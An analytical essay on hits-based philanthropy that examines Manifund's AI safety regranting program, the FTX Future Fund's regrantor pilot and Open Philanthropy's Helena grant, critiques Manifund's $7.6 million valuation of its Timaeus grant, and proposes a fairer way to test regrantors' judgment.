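In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to an organization called Helena for work on "policy related to health security." The grant was for biosecurity rather than AI safety, but it is one of the few hits-based decisions that a grantmaker has publicly defended to skeptics. An anonymous critic who worked in global health, and had once been turned down for a job at Open Philanthropy, noticed that Helena had no obvious record in the field. Old news stories reported that celebrities Helena had listed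 as members denied being involved. The critic asked what the money was for and why Helena was the right group to receive it.

The grant's investigator replied that they had called references to check Helena's claims and considered similar concerns. They had decided there was enough of a case for "a hits-based bet," especially since the foundation's standards for funding were lower at the time. Their contact with Helena had consisted of three phone calls and some emails, and there was no conflict of interest.

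Some readers thought this reply was enough. They argued that Open Philanthropy had never promised to justify every grant in public and already disclosed more than most foundations, and that policy work can fail if opponents learn about it early. Others answered that the reply described a process without giving a reason. They said that even a grant that is unlikely to succeed needs some explanation of how it could, and that people could use the term "hits-based" to defend any grant. One reader suggested letting a few trusted outsiders see the confidential details and rate the decision from 1 to 7.

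Six months later, another commenter wrote that Helena's recent work "basically fully justifies the grant," without saying what the work was. The same commenter argued that a success is strong evidence for a hits-based grant, while a failure is only weak evidence against one. That is correct for a single grant. If well-chosen long shots succeed 10% of the time and badly chosen ones 1% of the time, one success multiplies the odds that the grantmaker chooses well by ten, while one failure lowers them by only 9%. But twenty failures in a row would lower them by about 85%.

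Debate about Open Philanthropy's Helena grant alone was unlikely to settle whether the grant's investigator had good judgment. A list of all the investigator's long shots, with the forecasts made at the time, would have been much more informative. A DARPA program manager proposing the same grant would have had to tell the director in plain words what success would change and how anyone would know it had succeeded. Open Philanthropy could probably have published two sentences answering those questions without revealing anything confidential.

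## Individuals given their own budgets for AI safety grants

Manifund, an American charity, gives budgets to regrantors, mostly AI safety experts who keep their regular jobs. It publishes every grant with the regrantor's name, so it is where an outsider can come closest to judging grantmakers by their whole record rather than by one disputed grant. Regrantors come closer to deciding alone than Coefficient's staff do, but they handle far less money. According to Manifund, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. That is about $150,000 each, well under 1% of what an average DARPA program manager directs in a year.

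### How a regrant works

Manifund chooses most regrantors, and large donors can nominate others. In *Who we'd like as regrantors*, Manifund says it wants people with good taste, a supply of promising leads and the energy to pursue them, ideally for at least five hours a month. Past regrantors include Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, Evan Hubinger, who leads one at Anthropic, and Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS training program.

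The first 14 regrantors, in 2023, had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. In 2025 each had at least $100,000. A grant then takes four steps:

1. A donor gives money to Manifund as a whole or to particular regrantors. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% to cover its costs.
2. A regrantor finds a project, or picks one from the proposals on Manifund's website, and writes a public explanation.
3. Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable purpose.
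4. Manifund pays the recipient, in urgent cases less than a week after the regrantor's recommendation.

Regrantors don't need a colleague to agree that a project is a good idea. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but says it will "strongly defer" to the regrantor. It generally doesn't allow grants for lobbying or political campaigns. Regrantors can fund projects they are involved in, though Manifund looks at these more closely and generally won't let them pay their own salaries. DARPA's conflict-of-interest rules are much stricter.

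Manifund relies on making grants public to discourage favoritism. When it launched the program, a commenter objected that it had given $50,000 to Rachel Weinberg, the partner of its co-founder Austin Chen. Chen replied that he and Weinberg both had small budgets to test the website they were building, and invited readers to judge her grants, which were public.

Regrantors can get more money if Manifund likes their choices. In 2023, within weeks of the launch, Manifund added $50,000 each to the budgets of Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, a former hedge fund manager, according to its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. This was long before anyone could know how their grants would turn out.

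### The FTX Future Fund

Manifund took the idea from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Chen recalls in *What happened to impact markets?* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested the program and found its first large donor.

The Future Fund ran a much larger regranting program. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot that grew from 20 people to more than 100 regrantors by April 2022. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Staff screened each grant for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours.

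By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Eleven of these accounted for $23 million, and more than half of the regrantors had made no grants. Manifund later wrote that the program distributed about $100 million in total, but this may be the amount set aside, since to reach it regrantors would have had to more than triple their total in a few months.

The staff were pleased with the early results and thought they would have missed most of the projects without the regrantors. But they estimated that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to anyone. If so, only about $6 million depended on trusting a regrantor's judgment over their own. The regrantors' main contribution was finding projects, and a foundation could get most of that benefit by paying scouts and making the final decisions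 itself.

The Future Fund had another group of more than 50 people who could recommend grants but had no budgets, and it assigned people to the two groups partly at random. Comparing the groups' grants a few years later might have shown whether control of a budget led to better choices. The staff planned to review the trial systematically after it ended in the fall, but FTX went bankrupt that November. The June update is still the only public report of results.

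The fund also paid its regrantors, and part of their pay depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects itself. This gave them a reason to guess which projects the fund's staff would like, although the program was meant to find projects the staff would miss. Manifund's regrantors were unpaid at launch because Chen suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives.

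### Manifund's case for more money

Manifund wants to raise $2–5 million for 2026. It describes regrantors as "part-time program officers" whose judgment and contacts donors can use without setting up a foundation. Its best argument is that an expert may know two or three excellent people whom nobody else has noticed, while a professional with millions to spend has already funded the obvious choices. Adding ten regrantors is also easier than hiring ten employees.

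Joel Becker, one of the most active regrantors, gives this argument mixed support in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. He had expected his large professional network to be his advantage, but of his first eight grants, only one came from asking his contacts for suggestions and one from private knowledge he already had. He still stood by most of his choices, but he worried that each regrantor would quickly run out of good ideas as budgets grew. That favors many small budgets over a few large ones, and it makes a good record at $2 million a year weak evidence of how regrantors would do with $20 million.

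Speed is a weaker argument for regrantors than it used to be. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Regrantors are still useful when someone needs a small grant, such as $5,000, within a week.

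Manifund names six successes:

| Project | Regrants | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training | $143,000 | Merged into an organization with a $160 million grant |
| Robert Long's research on AI consciousness | $7,200 | Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million |
| Joseph Bloom and Neuronpedia, for tools to study the inside of AI models | $27,500 | Google DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia's tools |
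| WMDP, a test of AI models' dangerous knowledge | $190,000 | Became a standard test in its subfield |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $38,000 | Grew from a part-time operation to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming | $335,000 | Grew from eight people to about forty |

These grants add up to about $741,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors have given away. All were made in 2023 and 2024. Manifund drew up the list after asking an AI model to rank its past grants in hindsight.

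Apollo is the weakest example, as Manifund more or less concedes, because it had already raised $2 million elsewhere. Long's grant is the best evidence for individual discretion, because a committee waiting for applications would not have heard from him. He was unsure whether to ask AI companies for modest help with his research, and Becker thought this was absurd. Becker encouraged him to ask for funding and paid for five weeks of his time, so he could do research instead of applying for jobs.

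### Grants that fitted poorly

Manifund has also criticized some of its own grants. Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a staff review from April 2025, picks three favorites and three that suited the program less well:

- Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a new test of AI models. The details were confidential, Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that the test might help companies build more powerful AI.
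- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to an online magazine run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs.
- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group that may have been growing too fast for its managers.

The three poor fits cost $550,000, almost three times as much as the three favorites. Chen noticed that the poor fits were mostly large grants by one very busy person to an established organization. A busy person can spend a budget fastest by writing a big check to a group they already know, but this does little to find new projects.

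Richardson did not call any of these grants a waste of money, and two of the regrantors defended theirs. Gleave pointed out that SaferAI couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks said his WMDP grant was a better example because it was similar and had had more time to show results. Manifund now counts WMDP among its successes. Funding one's own projects is a bad way to use a program meant to find other people's, but the work may still be good.

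### Is the Timaeus grant worth $7.6 million?

Manifund claims in *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) that its first Timaeus grant alone justifies everything its regrantors have spent. The calculation treats donors as if they had bought shares in a startup.

Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors. In June 2026 it announced it was merging into Resolution, a new research organization that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. About half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus, but Manifund credits Timaeus with only 20% of the grant, or $32 million. That is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023, so the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million.

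Manifund says it treats all the money from one year as a single round of investment and assumes that Timaeus "sold" the same share of itself every year. The second assumption is a problem because a startup that sells new shares each year shrinks the stake of its earlier investors. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself every year, the 2023 donors would have kept only 51% of their original stake after three more rounds (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That would cut their $7.6 million to $3.9 million, less than the $5.2 million it is supposed to repay.

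The size of the grant is also uncertain. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs, so only $108 million is guaranteed. Changing one number at a time gives very different answers:

| Version of the calculation | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| Manifund's | $7.6 million |
| Only the guaranteed $108 million counts | $5.2 million |
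| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | $3.8 million |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | $19 million |
| Each year's donors get a new 20% share | $3.9 million |

The correct share of the credit is unknown. Coefficient describes Resolution as an organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK's AI Security Institute, and doesn't mention Timaeus in its short account of the grant.

A more basic problem is that the $160 million is a cost. An investor can sell shares in a successful startup, but Coefficient is spending this money in the hope of results. If Resolution discovers nothing, Manifund's method will still value the first grant at $7.6 million. The figure reflects how much another funder liked the people involved and how much more that funder now has to spend. Coefficient's giving to technical AI safety and related work rose from $168 million in 2024 to a planned $1 billion or more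 in 2026, so an equally good organization would have received much less two years earlier.

Timaeus might also have done just as well without Manifund. It said in its original proposal that it was waiting to hear from two other funders. One of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, soon gave it about three times as much. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got this money anyway. Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's founder, says the regrants let the team start months earlier and that the regrantors' public support helped persuade later funders. If there was an 80% chance that Timaeus would have reached the same point without the regrants, the regrantors deserve credit for about $1.5 million of the $7.6 million, plus the value of the earlier start.

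The grant is also an odd example of one person's judgment beating a committee's, because a committee would probably have approved it too, though perhaps more slowly. Hubinger gave the most of the four regrantors who contributed. He had mentored Hoogland and so knew things about him that other funders didn't. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting?* says that Weinberg and Kidd then added money because of Hubinger's endorsement. But Chen remembers that everyone thought Timaeus was "obviously good" and that regrantors hesitated only over whose budget should pay.

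Finally, Manifund chose Timaeus after seeing what happened to it. Its regrantors have backed 201 projects. If each had a 1% chance of ending up in a huge merger through luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would. Under hits-based giving, one success can justify 200 failures, so it is reasonable to ask whether the best grant justifies the cost of all the others. Answering that requires a measure of what the research achieved, which Manifund's figure doesn't provide.

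### A fair test for regrantors

A fair test would start with a complete list of grants, so that nobody could leave out the failures. Before each grant, the regrantor would write down a few predictions with probabilities, such as a 60% chance that the team publishes a paper within a year. The regrantor would also list the projects they seriously considered and turned down. After three or four years, outside judges would rate the results of all of these projects as best they could, without knowing which had received money.

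Manifund's grant index, *Where regrantors give*, covers all 331 grants, and anyone can download Manifund's data on projects and donations.

| What the test needs | What Manifund publishes |
|---|---|
| Every grant, with its date, amount and regrantor | Yes |
| The regrantor's reasons | For many grants |
| Predictions with probabilities | No |
| Rejected projects | Only proposals that people posted on the site |
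| Results | Some grantees' own reports |
| Ratings by outside judges | No |

Rejected projects are the hardest to identify. If a proposal on the website went unfunded, every regrantor may have disliked it, or nobody may have read it. Becker didn't fund some good projects because he expected better-qualified funders to support them. He also guessed that regrantors found most of their projects outside the website, where refusals leave no record.

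The 2025 program ran until June 2026 and made 146 grants, according to the grant index. Half were for about $6,000 or less, but six grants of more than $50,000 made up about a third of the money. Seven of the eight projects that received the most had at least two regrantors, although any regrantor could have acted alone. The research group Forethought received the largest total, $365,000 from five regrantors, after Nanda had asked it to apply.

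The index also shows which regrantors made enough grants for a test to measure their judgment. Kidd made 38 of the 146 grants, so three predictions for each would give 114 chances to check his judgment in about a year. Another regrantor, Alexandra Bates, made only two grants, of $50,000 each. The results of two grants would reveal little about her judgment, just as two programs reveal little about a DARPA manager's.

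Researchers could start a cheaper test now by showing Manifund's new public proposals to several professional grantmakers, with the regrantors' decisions and comments hidden, and asking for scores. The scores would show which of the regrantors' grants a panel would have rejected. If those grants later did as well as the rest, that would be evidence for giving individuals discretion. If there were hardly any such grants, regrantors would be adding speed and contacts but not much independent judgment.

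Some grantees have made such follow-up easier by reporting disappointing results. Timaeus asked for $670,000 in a second proposal on Manifund and received $80,680. Its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) covers the four proposed projects. Two led to papers other than the ones planned. Timaeus never built a proposed detector for hidden behavior in AI models or started a project on one way users get around models' safety training. It blames the missing money and changed priorities, which is fair given that it received 12% of what it asked for. Manifund's $7.6 million calculation does not reflect any of this.

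### What a regrantor can't do

A DARPA program manager who had funded those four projects would have set milestones for each and could have moved the money when priorities changed. The researchers at Timaeus made the changes themselves. That may have been the better arrangement, since they knew the work best, but it means a regrantor's main contribution usually ends once the money arrives.

Regrantors also have no common goal. In the 2025 program they paid for software to test AI models, a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI, a blogging fellowship and many students' travel. A DARPA manager would have picked one problem and paid several teams to attack it in different ways. Manifund encourages regrantors to issue their own calls for proposals, but regrantors' budgets are small. Chen estimates that $10,000 pays one person for a month or two, so $100,000 would buy 10–20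 months of one person's work, enough for one small team.

Becker gave AI Digest, a group that makes interactive explanations of AI, four payments totaling $72,000 between July and December 2025. Paying in stages is a partial substitute for milestones because it lets a regrantor stop if the work goes badly, although it doesn't let them change its direction.

Most regrants are closer to DARPA's exploratory seedlings than to its programs. A DARPA manager whose seedling works can ask the director for tens of millions of dollars to continue, while a regrantor in the same position depends on Coefficient or another large funder to fund further work.
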